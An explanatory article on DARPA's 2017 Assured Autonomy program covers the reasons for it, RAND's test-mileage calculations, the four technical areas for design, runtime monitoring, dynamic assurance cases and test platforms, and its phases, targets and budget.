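# DARPA's Assured Autonomy program: its origins, its call for proposals and its structure

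## What problem was the program meant to solve, and how did it start?

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA announced it in August 2017. The program dealt with vehicles and other machines that rely on machine learning to operate with little human supervision, such as drones and driverless cars. It aimed to find ways to show that these machines are safe, both before they enter service and while they are running.

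DARPA mostly pays companies and universities to do research, usually in programs that last a few years. Each program has a manager who frames the problem, helps choose the research teams and oversees their work. Assured Autonomy belonged to DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which works on computing and software. Sandeep Neema was the program manager when it launched.

### Two kinds of brakes

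Neema (2017) used car brakes to explain the problem in *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides for potential applicants. In a brake-by-wire car, pressing the pedal sends an electrical signal to a controller, which sets the braking force. The driver still decides when to brake. Neema's harder example was a car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision. A trained neural network interprets the scene using input from a vision sensor, and an adaptive controller learns how the car responds. Neema wrote that engineers can provide safety assurance for the manual version but not for the automatic one.

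Both cars are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment. The network and the adaptive controller are learning-enabled components (LECs). DARPA's web page *Assured Autonomy* defines an LEC as a component whose behavior comes from "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a "learning process" while operating in changing, unstructured surroundings. A cyber-physical system with one or more LECs is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system (LE-CPS). DARPA deliberately kept the definition of an LEC broad because it wanted tools that would work for more than one kind of learning. The definition covers image classifiers, control policies that a machine learns by trial and error, and software that learns how a vehicle moves.

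Neema's slides define assurance as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence". Engineers often support such a declaration with an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system's safety to the evidence for them. For the manual brakes, the top claim might be that the car stops within a certain distance once the driver presses the pedal. Narrower claims about the sensor, the controller and the brakes themselves would support that claim, and test results would support the narrower claims. A reviewer can then ask what evidence supports each step of the argument.

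### Why the usual methods fell short

Safety engineers had traditionally followed strict development standards and then tested the finished system to show that it complied. In DARPA's (2017) announcement of the program, Neema objected that these standards were mainly for systems with a human in the loop. A standard for manual brakes, for example, need not include requirements for perception and judgment, because the driver is responsible for noticing a child in the road. A car that has to notice the child itself needs a standard that includes them.

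He also pointed out that existing approaches assume a system stops learning once it is deployed. If the car's controller keeps adjusting itself after a test in March, the results no longer describe it by June.

In Neema's account, the state of the art in 2017 was model-driven design. Engineers build models of a system, then either prove mathematically that the models have the required properties (formal verification) or run them through many simulated situations. The evidence is only as good as the models and the coverage of the tests. Neema thought this worked only for "non-learning systems operating in well-characterized environments". In a trained network, the rule that separates a pedestrian from a shadow is spread over a large set of numbers, so engineers have no short description of it to check. DARPA's program page goes further and describes common machine learning techniques as "inherently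 unpredictable" and lacking the mathematical framework needed to guarantee that they behave correctly.

Not all of these objections apply to every system. If developers freeze a network after training, it stays the same once deployed, but it still lacks a usable model. The adaptive controller in Neema's example has both problems. DARPA's definition of an LEC covers both kinds of system, so a method that works only for frozen networks would solve only part of the problem DARPA stated.

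DARPA also saw drawbacks in keeping a human operator in control. Machines that need constant supervision save little labor, and sharing control between person and machine creates new difficulties. But making machines more independent in uncertain surroundings increasingly meant using more machine learning, which removed the predictability that safety-critical uses depend on.

DARPA proposed continual assurance, in which engineers provisionally assure a system's safety at design time, and that assurance is then monitored, updated and re-evaluated during operation as the system and its surroundings change. Neema preferred an approach based on goals to one based on prescribed procedures. Developers would state what the system must do and must never do, then produce evidence that it meets those goals. DARPA divided the work into four technical areas for design, monitoring, the assurance case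 and the test vehicles.

### Why not just test-drive the vehicles?

A simpler proposal, which DARPA's announcement calls "equivalent levels of safety", was for regulators to let an autonomous vehicle replace a human-operated one if it had accidents no more often. This would require driving the vehicle far enough to measure its accident rate, but not understanding its neural network.

Neema dismissed this on his first slide with three numbers: 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. He credited them to a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. In that report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to show that fully autonomous cars are reliable. Their benchmark was the safety record of American drivers. In 2013, US road crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

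The easiest case to calculate is a car that never has a fatal crash during testing. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through that mile safely. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If the car really were as dangerous as F implies, a long clean run would be unlikely, and the tester's confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F is

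C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For small F, ln(R) is very close to −F. At 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3.0, so the tester needs roughly 3/F miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, every day of the year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. That fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years to finish. The calculation assumes no deaths during the test, so a single death would mean driving more miles.

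Real cars will have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%, again at 95% confidence. This measurement requires about 96 deaths. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for that many deaths to occur, which would take about 400 years.

The 11 billion miles on Neema's slide come from a more demanding test. Suppose that autonomous cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The tester wants to show that they are safer at 95% confidence, and also wants an 80% chance that the test will detect the difference (its "power"). The number of miles is

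n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile, λ₁ is the rate for the autonomous cars, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power. The result is 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years, which Kalra and Paddock round to 11 billion and 500. Over that distance the autonomous cars would kill about 99 people and human drivers about 124. The test has to be that long because a smaller gap could easily be luck. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

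| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures, a rate no worse than the human one | 12.5 years (275 million miles) | 2 months (3.9 million miles) | 1 month (1.6 million miles) |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 400 years (8.8 billion miles) | 5.7 years (125 million miles) | 2.3 years (51 million miles) |
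| A rate 20% better than the human one | 500 years (11 billion miles) | 7.3 years (161 million miles) | 3 years (65 million miles) |

The last two columns weaken the slogan on the slide somewhat, because a determined company could measure crash rates, and perhaps injury rates, by driving. Only death rates would take centuries to measure, because deaths are rare. A larger fleet would shorten the time needed, but not the distance.

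In other ways the estimates are optimistic. They treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and, according to later testimony from RAND, 1.12 in 2015. In the journal version of the study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) added that developers will probably improve their cars during a test lasting many years, and may then need still more miles because the technology has changed. This bears on DARPA's problem because a car that learns while it drives keeps changing even when its developers don't modify it.

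The RAND report contains no estimate of what the test driving would cost, and Neema did not explain where the $6 billion came from. Spread over 11 billion miles, it comes to about 55 cents a mile, so it may be an ordinary running cost per mile multiplied by the distance. DARPA's public announcement was vaguer than the slide and used the phrase "millions of physical trials, perhaps spanning decades".

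Kalra and Paddock listed simulation, which could reduce the miles of test driving needed, among the methods worth developing. DARPA was less hopeful. It wrote in the announcement that simulation had reduced the number of physical trials needed but offered "very little confidence", especially about unlikely and disastrous events. DARPA did not explain why, but Neema's point about models suggests a possible reason. Simulated miles count as evidence only if the simulator matches the world, and engineers have the least data for checking that match when accidents are rare.

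Researchers have since made simulation much more efficient. *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), from Mcity, the University of Michigan's center for driverless-vehicle research, describes a system in which AI-trained vehicles make dangerous maneuvers around the car under test, so that emergencies come up far more often than on a real road. Mcity reported that this reduced the miles required by 99.99%. The same reduction would cut RAND's 11.3 billion miles to about 1.1 million, which the imaginary fleet could drive in under three weeks. DARPA's 2017 judgment about the number of miles therefore looks too pessimistic. Its doubt about whether simulated emergencies resemble real ones is harder to settle, and reducing the miles does not help with a system that changes after the test.

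### Where the idea came from

Pentagon advisers and officials had been making similar arguments for two years. In May 2015 the Office of the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy for testing autonomous systems, which Neema quoted on the same slide as the RAND figures. In it, the office called testing every possible state and every range of inputs "an unachievable goal" and asked for a fundamental change in how the military checks such systems. Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Autonomy Communities of Interest*, a Pentagon web page that carries the strategy, lists "state-space explosion" as one difficulty, meaning the rapid growth in possible combinations as conditions are added. Ten conditions that can each be on or off give 1,024 cases to test, and thirty give more than a billion.

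In June 2016 the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, published a study of autonomy in which trust was the central issue. The board wanted designers to build autonomous systems that are trustworthy for their missions. It also wanted people or other machines to be able to tell whether a deployed system is working reliably and within its competence, and to act if it is not. DARPA's announcement cites the study and repeats these two goals almost word for word. Continual assurance also covers both design and operation, so the board's report is probably the program's closest thing to a blueprint.

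The board concluded that the Department of Defense had to adopt autonomy faster, partly because adversaries would use it too, and it treated lack of trust as an obstacle to adoption. DARPA took the same view. In its budget request, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (February 2018), DARPA promised that Assured Autonomy would let the military deploy learning systems "more rapidly and efficiently" and trust them to operate safely.

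The same budget document calls the program "an outgrowth from" Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), an earlier DARPA program. XAI paid researchers to build machine learning systems that can explain their conclusions in a form that military users understand. Both programs are concerned with trust. An explanation helps a person decide whether to rely on a particular recommendation, while an assurance case is meant to support a claim about how the whole system will behave, including when nobody has time to read an explanation. It is unclear how much XAI shaped the new program, because the budget document gives no further detail and neither Neema's slides nor the August 2017 announcement mentions XAI.

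One change of wording between these documents may matter more. In Neema's slides the goal was to guarantee safety in "adversarial environments", but six months later the budget document used "uncertain environments" in an otherwise nearly identical sentence. The later goal is weaker, because an adversary looks for the input that makes a system fail, while uncertain surroundings may never produce it. DARPA gave no reason for the change, which may have been an editor's choice.

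### The launch

On 17 July 2017 DARPA (2017) invited researchers to a Proposers Day, a meeting where the agency explains a planned program and possible applicants look for partners. It took place on 15 August at DARPA's conference center in Arlington, Virginia, with room for 175 people. Participants could give two-minute talks about their organizations and book private meetings with Neema. DARPA announced the program the day after the meeting.

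The formal call for proposals, numbered HR001117S0045, followed on 18 August. It was a broad agency announcement (BAA), which states a problem and leaves the method to the proposers. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), the federal contracting notice for the BAA, records an amendment on 28 August. The amendment made clear that researchers who sent in an optional abstract for feedback could submit a full proposal whatever the feedback was. Abstracts were due on 6 September, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017). The magazine and the republished contracting notice both give 19 October 2017 as the deadline for full proposals.

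## What did DARPA ask researchers to build?

Neema presented his plan for the program on 15 August 2017, three days before DARPA issued the BAA. Some details may have changed in between, but Military & Aerospace Electronics listed the same four technical areas (TAs) and three phases when it summarized the BAA on 22 August. Teams could bid for work on design tools (TA1), monitoring and control (TA2), assurance cases (TA3) or test vehicles (TA4).

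Neema's example of a test vehicle, which he labeled "notional", was an autonomous surface ship that has to avoid collisions and trail another vessel. The real work concentrated on air, land and underwater vehicles, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021), the program's software-sharing website. But the ship is the only example in Neema's slides that involves all four areas, so it is the best guide to how he expected them to fit together.

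### Evidence with conditions attached

Neema put the program's central idea on a slide headed "Key Insight". He expected new versions of the usual modeling, verification and testing methods to produce "conditional evidence" for a learning-enabled system, and he added a "Monitor & Guard" that runs while the system operates.

He didn't define conditional evidence in detail, but he wrote that the design teams might give the monitoring teams conditions to monitor and assumptions to validate. He most likely meant that conditional evidence supports a claim only while certain stated assumptions hold, and that monitors check whether they do.

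Suppose the ship has a neural network that recognizes fishing boats in camera images. During design, engineers show that it does this reliably in daylight when visibility is at least two miles. Their result supports the claim that the ship will keep clear of fishing boats, but only in those conditions. At sea, a monitor measures the light and the visibility. If fog cuts visibility below two miles, the network may still work, but nobody has evidence that it does, so the software that evaluates the assurance case stops counting the result as support for the claim. The ship can then slow down or call a human operator.

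During design, engineers prove that if the assumptions (A) hold, then the safety claim (C) holds. The monitor then checks whether A holds now, and if it does, so does C. This is easier than proving C for every sea the ship might sail, because engineers only have to prove it for a limited set of conditions and recognize when the ship has left them.

The list of assumptions is the weak point. If nobody thought about salt spray on the camera lens, the ship has no monitor for it, and the assurance case will look sound when it isn't. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes monitoring tools that keep a system "within or close to analyzed behavior", but strictly, the assurance argument covers only behavior within what was analyzed. A proof that assumes two miles of visibility is not evidence about what happens at one and a half.

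### Design for Assurance (TA1)

TA1 teams would build tools for designing and checking systems with learned parts. Neema wanted the tools to cover neural networks as well as decision trees, graphical models and several other kinds of learned model. Researchers first had to find ways to represent the learned parts in an engineering model. They could then produce evidence in three ways, listed on Neema's slide as "architecture induced", "formally proved" and "coverage based".

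Architecture-induced evidence comes from the way engineers connect the components. If every command to the rudder has to pass through a small conventional program that limits the rudder angle, engineers can show that the angle stays within the limit without analyzing the ship's network that issues them. Neema asked for "compositional" architectures, in which engineers establish the properties of each component separately and then combine them into properties of the whole ship.

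Neema asked for formal proof methods that cover both safety and liveness. A safety property means that something bad never happens, such as a collision. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as reaching port. Engineers need both, because a ship that never leaves the dock could satisfy the safety property without ever reaching port.

A single artificial neuron can show how a proof about a neural network works and why it comes with conditions. The neuron in this example computes 2x − y and outputs zero if the result is negative. If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, the smallest possible output is 2×1 − 1 = 1 and the largest is 2×2 − 0 = 4. This proves, without testing, that the output stays between 1 and 4 for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. But the proof no longer applies if x falls to 0.2, so a monitor has to check that x stays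 between 1 and 2.

Real networks have thousands or millions of neurons. When a verification tool passes these ranges from one layer to the next, they tend to widen until they are too loose to prove anything useful, while exact methods can take far too long. This is one reason Neema asked for "scalable" methods. Perception adds another difficulty, because engineers can easily write down a range for x but have no comparable way to specify which arrays of pixels show a fishing boat.

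Coverage-based evidence comes from simulation and testing. Neema wanted better ways to test a wider range of situations and, separately, simulators that push a system into behavior its designers didn't anticipate. A simulator built to find failures might show that the ship turns the wrong way when two ferries cross in front of it at dusk. The designers could fix that fault, but they couldn't use it to estimate how often the ship will fail in normal use.

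The last TA1 task was to generate monitors automatically from design models. If a proof assumes that x is between 1 and 2, a tool could turn that assumption into code that checks x at sea. This avoids the risk that a programmer miscopies or forgets the condition. The program's portal later listed one such tool, a specialized language that generates monitoring code in C with strict timing guarantees.

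DARPA expected TA1 teams to deliver tools that engineers could add to their existing design process. The teams also had to supply evidence for TA3 to use. They had to demonstrate the tools on "appropriate portions" of the challenge problems, the test tasks set by the TA4 teams, so a TA1 team could succeed without assuring a whole vehicle.

### Assurance Monitoring and Control (TA2)

TA2 covered the software that runs on the vehicle. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, part of the work was to build safety constraints into the learning process while still meeting the learning objectives. Neema's slide gives safe reinforcement learning as an example. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

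Subtracting points for dangerous behavior may not prevent it, because the system can still earn a higher total by taking the risk. Suppose the ship earns one point for each minute it stays behind its target and loses 50 for a near miss. If a near miss lets it trail the target for another hour, it gains 10 points overall. With a constraint, the learning algorithm looks for the highest reward only among behaviors that keep the risk below a fixed limit, so behavior that exceeds the limit is ruled out however much reward it would earn.

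This also matters for systems that keep learning after deployment. A proof could stay valid through updates if it covered a whole family of networks and only updates that stayed within that family were allowed. Neema didn't describe such a scheme, but without some limit on learning, the conditional evidence from TA1 would soon be out of date.

TA2 teams were also to build monitors that enforce hard safety limits. These monitors must act before the ship reaches a limit. For example, if the ship must stay 500 meters from other vessels and needs 400 meters to turn away, the monitor has to intervene 900 meters from a stationary vessel in its path, and farther away if the other vessel is approaching. Other monitors would enforce architectural constraints, such as the rule that rudder commands can reach the rudder by only one route.

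Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from a company in the program, describes the usual arrangement, in which a monitor detects unsafe or unexpected behavior in the learned component and the system switches to a safe alternative. The component may still contain "surprises", but they can no longer affect safety. Ideally, engineers formally verify the architecture surrounding the component.

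The arrangement wasn't new. Collins Aerospace cited a 2013 Air Force Research Laboratory report on it and a standard, ASTM F3269-17, that applies the same approach to unmanned aircraft. The arrangement also requires a safe alternative. A ship can usually slow down in open water, but doing so in a narrow channel with traffic behind it could cause a collision.

The third kind of monitor would detect distribution shift, which means that the data a system receives no longer resembles its training data. This is the closest the plan comes to dealing with assumptions that nobody wrote down. Such a monitor might flag images taken through salt spray as unusual, even if no engineer had thought about spray.

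One simple method is to mix training images with recent ones and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If it does much better than guessing, for example by being right 95% of the time, the recent images differ from the training images. This works for a batch of images, but the ship may have to judge a single image within seconds. A change in the images, such as a different sea color, also may not affect performance, so Neema asked for ways to assess how well the learning algorithm performs as its surroundings diverge from those it trained in.

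### Dynamic Assurance (TA3)

TA3 researchers had to combine the proofs, test results and monitor readings into an argument about the whole vehicle. Their main product was a dynamic assurance case, which software re-evaluates during operation, along with the tools to build and evaluate it. In Neema's diagram, engineers would derive the dynamic case from the one they made at design time and keep the two linked.

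Assurance cases are usually written for people to read, but software can't re-evaluate an argument unless its parts have an exact meaning. Neema therefore asked for a formal semantics, or precise rules for working out whether a claim follows from its evidence and how much confidence to place in it. He also wanted tools that divide assurance cases into modules and generate them automatically from a system's design. For example, if engineers replace the ship's camera, they could regenerate the part of the argument about the camera without changing the rest.

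Neema gave no formula for confidence, but basic probability shows what is at stake. Let P(C | A) be the probability that the safety claim holds when the assumptions do, and P(A) the probability that the assumptions hold now. Then

P(C) ≥ P(C | A) × P(A).

Suppose the design work gives 99.9% for the first and the monitors give 98% for the second. Confidence in the claim is then at least 97.9%. Better proofs that raised the 99.9% to 99.99% would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to that minimum, while raising the monitors' figure from 98% to 99% would add about one point. If fog reduces P(A) to 60%, the guaranteed confidence falls to about 60% as well, however good the proofs are.

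The problem grows with the size of the argument. If a claim depends on 100 independent assumptions, each 99% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is about 37%. A large assurance case therefore needs very reliable monitors, or an argument that still supports its claim if one piece of evidence fails.

Researchers were already developing assurance cases of this kind. In March 2017, five months before the BAA, Calinescu and colleagues described a method called ENTRUST in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*. Engineers using ENTRUST leave part of the argument blank at design time because the evidence for it doesn't exist yet. In one example, an unmanned underwater vehicle chooses a new configuration during a mission. The software checks that this configuration meets the vehicle's requirements and uses the result to complete the argument. DARPA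 extended this goal to systems whose learned components are hard to analyze.

One group in the program based its approach on a running estimate of confidence. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) calls these estimates "assurance measures" and reports a trial on an aviation platform that used a deep neural network. According to *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022), a paper on related methods, Asaadi and colleagues proposed to use the estimates by having the system consult its dynamic assurance case when deciding whether to take contingency action. On Neema's ship, this could mean dropping back from the target when confidence falls too low.

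A confidence figure can also be wrong. If the software reports 98% confidence when the true figure is 80%, the ship will carry on when it should drop back. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* lists assurance for the approach itself, and so for the measures it produces, as remaining work.

Neema's plan also leaves open what happens after a major change, such as retraining the network on land. Re-evaluating the old evidence isn't enough after such a change, because some of it concerns the previous version of the network. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) treats handling these changes as a separate phase after deployment. It discusses ReASSURE, a method that identifies which parts of an assurance case a change affects and which evidence engineers should regenerate first.

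### Integration and Experimentation Platforms (TA4)

TA4 teams would provide the vehicles and the challenge problems. Neema wanted platforms that were relevant to the military and could accept learned components. Other researchers had to be able to use them, if necessary through a detailed simulator or a substitute vehicle. TA4 teams would also supply design models, explain the technical difficulties to the other teams and run experiments to test the assurance.

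For the ship, TA4 would first give everyone a description of the vessel and a set of encounters at sea. TA1 would send its evidence and conditional evidence to TA3, and could tell TA2 which conditions to monitor. TA2 would supply the ship's monitors and pass their readings to TA3 as "monitored evidence". TA3 would build the assurance case and work with TA4 to install it on board. TA3 was also to guide TA1 and TA2, presumably because the team that assembles the argument can see which evidence is missing.

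Neema planned three stages for the ship, one in each phase of the program. The stages focus on COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

| Phase | What the ship learns | What the assurance case covers | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To recognize objects and infer what they can do and how the rules apply to them | Obeying the collision rules | Simulation |
| 2 | To understand an evading vessel's tactics and choose a course of action | Obeying the collision rules while reinforcement learning guides the ship | Simulation |
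| 3 | To predict how the evader and the ship itself move | Trailing the evader while reinforcement learning guides the ship | Physical test on a substitute vehicle |

In the first phase, learning affects what the ship recognizes. A motor vessel normally has to give way to a sailing boat or a boat that is fishing, so if the network mistakes a fishing boat for a motorboat, the ship may follow the wrong rule even if its steering program works correctly. In the second phase, learning also affects where the ship goes, so engineers can no longer rely on a fixed program to turn a correct identification into a legal maneuver.

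The ship starts learning to pursue an evader in phase 2, but the assurance case doesn't cover trailing until phase 3. The task is much harder by then, because the evader has a reason to behave unpredictably and may break the rules. An assurance case that assumes other vessels follow the rules would not hold if the evader broke them. This last phase comes closest to the "adversarial environments" in Neema's original goal.

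### Rules for proposers

DARPA expected to fund several teams in each area, but a team that won TA4 work could not take part in TA1, TA2 or TA3, even as a subcontractor. Neema didn't give a reason, but the rule probably kept platform teams from choosing problems that suited their own tools. It also meant that a shipbuilder with a promising monitoring method would have had to choose between providing a platform and working on the method under the program.

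Neema expected the program to use two platforms, to show "domain agnosticism". A method that worked on both a ship and an aircraft would be less likely to depend on the peculiarities of either. Teams in the first three areas had to plan for both platforms but price the second as an option, so DARPA could decide later whether to pay for it. TA4 teams had to include support for two research teams in their basic bid and offer support for more as an option.

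DARPA encouraged, but didn't require, teams to submit a single bid covering TA1 to TA3. Teams that bid for less had to explain how their work would connect with everyone else's, and should expect to join an integrated team after the program began. DARPA probably wanted this integration because the evidence has to pass between the areas. If a TA1 tool expresses its assumptions in a form that a TA2 monitor can't use, the conditional evidence has little value. Neema called strong interaction among the teams "critical to program success" and listed an Associate Contractor Agreement, under which contractors share information and coordinate their work.

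Some bidders accepted the invitation. Gabor Karsai of Vanderbilt University quotes his team's proposal in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*. The team proposed a suite of design tools as well as components for use in operation. It planned to turn the assurance argument into "a dynamic, operational concept", which fits the reading of Neema's slides above. A team from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota also planned work across the first three areas, from verification to monitors and assurance cases.

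The TA4 teams hadn't written their challenge problems when bidders prepared their proposals, so each TA1, TA2 or TA3 proposal had to include at least one example problem, with the measurements and milestones the team expected to reach in each phase. The examples gave DARPA something concrete to judge, although bidders could choose ones that suited their methods.

Finally, the platforms, including their sensors, computers and software, had to be unclassified, and the challenge problems had to be free of restrictions. Neema gave no reason for this either, but DARPA intended to release the resulting tools publicly for commercial and military use. Universities can also join unclassified work more easily, and DARPA had opened the Proposers Day to foreign nationals. The TA4 teams had to keep the main technical difficulties while removing anything sensitive. For the ship, they could describe an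 evader that changes course without warning, but they couldn't base it on classified knowledge of how a real adversary would try to escape.

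## What were the phases, targets and budget?

Neema planned 48 months of research, from May 2018 to April 2022, in three phases.

| Phase | Planned dates | Work for the design, monitoring and assurance-case teams (TA1 to TA3) | Final event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (18 months) | May 2018 to October 2019 | Do the basic research and build first versions of the tools and algorithms | Phase 1 demonstration |
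| 2 (15 months) | November 2019 to January 2021 | Make them work on larger systems | Phase 2 demonstration |
| 3 (15 months) | February 2021 to April 2022 | Finish them and fit them together | Capstone demonstration |

In each phase, the platform teams (TA4) would write challenge problems and then run experiments with the other teams' work.

The example ship has its only physical test in the capstone. This is cheap and safe, but it leaves the hardest check until last. If a monitor worked in the simulator and then failed at sea because of spray or vibration, its developers would have little time to fix it.

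### The targets

Neema also showed bidders how much he wanted the technology to improve in each phase.

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalability (TA1) | 10+ dimensions; not applicable to LECs | 20 dimensions, 1–2 LECs (low) | 40 dimensions, 2–4 LECs (mid) | 100 dimensions, 4–6 LECs (high) |
| Monitoring overhead (TA2) | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
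| Dynamic assurance (TA3) | Not applicable | 10 pieces of conditional evidence | 100 pieces | 1,000 pieces |
| Physical trials needed for assurance (TA4) | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1 times as many | 0.01 times as many | 0.001 times as many |

The first row gives the size of system that the design tools can verify, measured in dimensions. A dimension is one of the quantities that describe the system at a given moment. The ship's position takes two, and its heading, speed and rate of turn bring the total to five. Each nearby vessel adds about four more. Twenty dimensions would cover the ship and three other vessels, while 100 would cover the ship and 23 others in a busy harbor.

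Each extra dimension multiplies the number of possible situations. If a tool divided every quantity into ten ranges and checked each combination, 20 dimensions would produce 10²⁰ combinations and 100 would produce 10¹⁰⁰. No computer could check them all in either case, so a useful tool has to prove things about large groups of situations at once.

The number of dimensions is a rough guide to difficulty. A tool may handle 100 quantities that change in simple proportion to each other more easily than five that interact in complicated ways. It is also unclear how to count the dimensions of a camera image. A black-and-white image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 307,200 numbers, and if each one were a dimension, the phase 3 target would only cover an image of ten by ten pixels. Neema presumably meant the dimensions of the state of the vehicle and its surroundings. He didn't define "low", "mid" and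 "high", but they probably describe the complexity of the LECs, since he asked bidders about both their number and complexity.

A team could also reach 100 dimensions by simplifying its model so much that engineers could learn little about the real ship from a proof about the model. Neema seems to have expected this, because he asked bidders to explain how they would trade off model accuracy against scalability.

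Monitoring overhead is the computing that monitors add, as a percentage of what the system normally uses. Suppose the ship's software normally keeps its computer 60% busy. Monitors with a 50% overhead would raise that to 90%, while a 10% overhead would raise it to 66%. The difference matters most on small drones and underwater vehicles, where a bigger computer adds weight and drains the battery.

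The table has no figure for how many hazards the monitors should catch, how quickly they should react or how often they may raise false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would easily meet the computing-power target, because it would use almost no computing power. Even a monitor that raises a false alarm only once in every 1,000 checks will raise 36 an hour if it checks the ship's surroundings ten times a second, and its operators will soon stop trusting it.

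For dynamic assurance, Neema counted the pieces of conditional evidence in the dynamic assurance case. The count is a reasonable test of whether a team's software can handle a large argument, which he had asked bidders about, but a poor test of whether the argument is sound. A team could split one proof into ten smaller ones and get ten times the score. All 1,000 pieces might also depend on the same simulator, so one error in it would undermine them all. A longer argument can even be weaker, since each extra assumption a claim depends on is another that can fail.

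### What would a thousandfold cut in trials mean?

The last target is closest to the program's purpose, because DARPA wanted an alternative to endless testing. Neema didn't define "trial", but for the ship a trial could be one encounter with another vessel.

The formula behind RAND's mileage estimate also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when the only evidence is n trials that all succeeded. The tester can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

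| Stage | Trials | Failure rate that the trials can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.03% to 0.003% |
| Phase 1 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.3% to 0.03% |
| Phase 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 3% to 0.3% |
| Phase 3 | 10 to 100 | 26% to 3% |

A ship that fails a quarter of the time could therefore still get through ten encounters without a failure. The rest of the evidence needed to reach the same level of assurance as before has to come from the design work and the monitors.

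Suppose the goal is to show a failure rate of no more than 0.03%, which would normally take 10,000 trials. Engineers could prove that the ship is safe in 99.9% of the encounters it will have and run trials only on the other 0.1%. Ten successes in ten trials would show, at 95% confidence, that the ship fails in at most 26% of those remaining encounters. Its overall failure rate would then be at most 0.1% × 26% = 0.026%, which meets the goal. By the same reasoning, the proofs would have to cover 90% of encounters to meet the phase 1 target and 99% to meet the phase 2 target.

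The safety claim then depends on the proofs being correct. If the ship fails in one in 1,000 of the encounters that the engineers thought they had proved safe, its overall failure rate is at least 0.1%, more than three times the goal. Ten trials on other kinds of encounter would not reveal the mistake. The engineers also need to know how often each kind of encounter occurs, which is hard to estimate for rare ones.

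Neema didn't specify how much confidence the smaller number of trials had to support, so a team could have met the target by accepting weaker assurance. The baseline is also uncertain, because DARPA wrote of millions of trials in its public announcement. The same reduction from one million would leave 1,000 trials instead of 10 to 100.

### How firm were the targets?

Neema labeled the table as being for "illustration purposes" and asked bidders to propose measures that suited their own methods. They had to state what their methods could already do and explain how they would increase the scale tenfold. He also asked how they would get monitoring overhead below 10%.

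This flexibility made sense because the teams would be building very different things. A count of dimensions, for example, means little for a tool that tests image classifiers. But if each team chose its own measures, DARPA would have had trouble comparing the teams. The table shows what DARPA hoped to achieve, but it can't serve as a pass mark for the program because the measures in the winning proposals may have been stricter or looser.

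### Where the money came from

In May 2017, three months before the launch, DARPA's yearly budget request to Congress had no entry for Assured Autonomy in the project that later funded it, which was then called Language Understanding and Symbiotic Automation. The plans for XAI, DARPA's earlier program on explainable AI, did include work on "predictable and trustable autonomous operations in uncertain and adversarial environments". By February 2018, DARPA had dropped that work from XAI's plans and given Assured Autonomy its own entry. This is probably what DARPA meant when it called the new program an outgrowth of XAI.

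DARPA's planned spending on the whole project in fiscal 2018 was the same in both requests, at $82.108 million. To make room for $14.7 million for Assured Autonomy, DARPA took money from three existing programs: $5.4 million from XAI, $2.9 million from a program on translating less common languages, and $6.4 million from a text-analysis program.

The US government's fiscal year starts in October and takes its name from the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2018 ran until September 2018. These are the amounts, in millions of dollars, that DARPA listed in February 2018 and that DARPA listed in March 2019:

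| Fiscal year | Assured Autonomy, February 2018 | Assured Autonomy, March 2019 | XAI, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 14.70 | 15.70 | 17.45 |
| 2019 | 18.02 (request) | 17.52 | 18.83 |
| 2020 | – | 25.55 (request) | 26.05 (request) |

The March 2019 figures for Assured Autonomy total $58.77 million. Of this, DARPA had provided $33.22 million for fiscal 2018, which was over, and fiscal 2019, for which Congress had approved funds. The other $25.55 million was a request for fiscal 2020, so the total is not the amount DARPA had spent.

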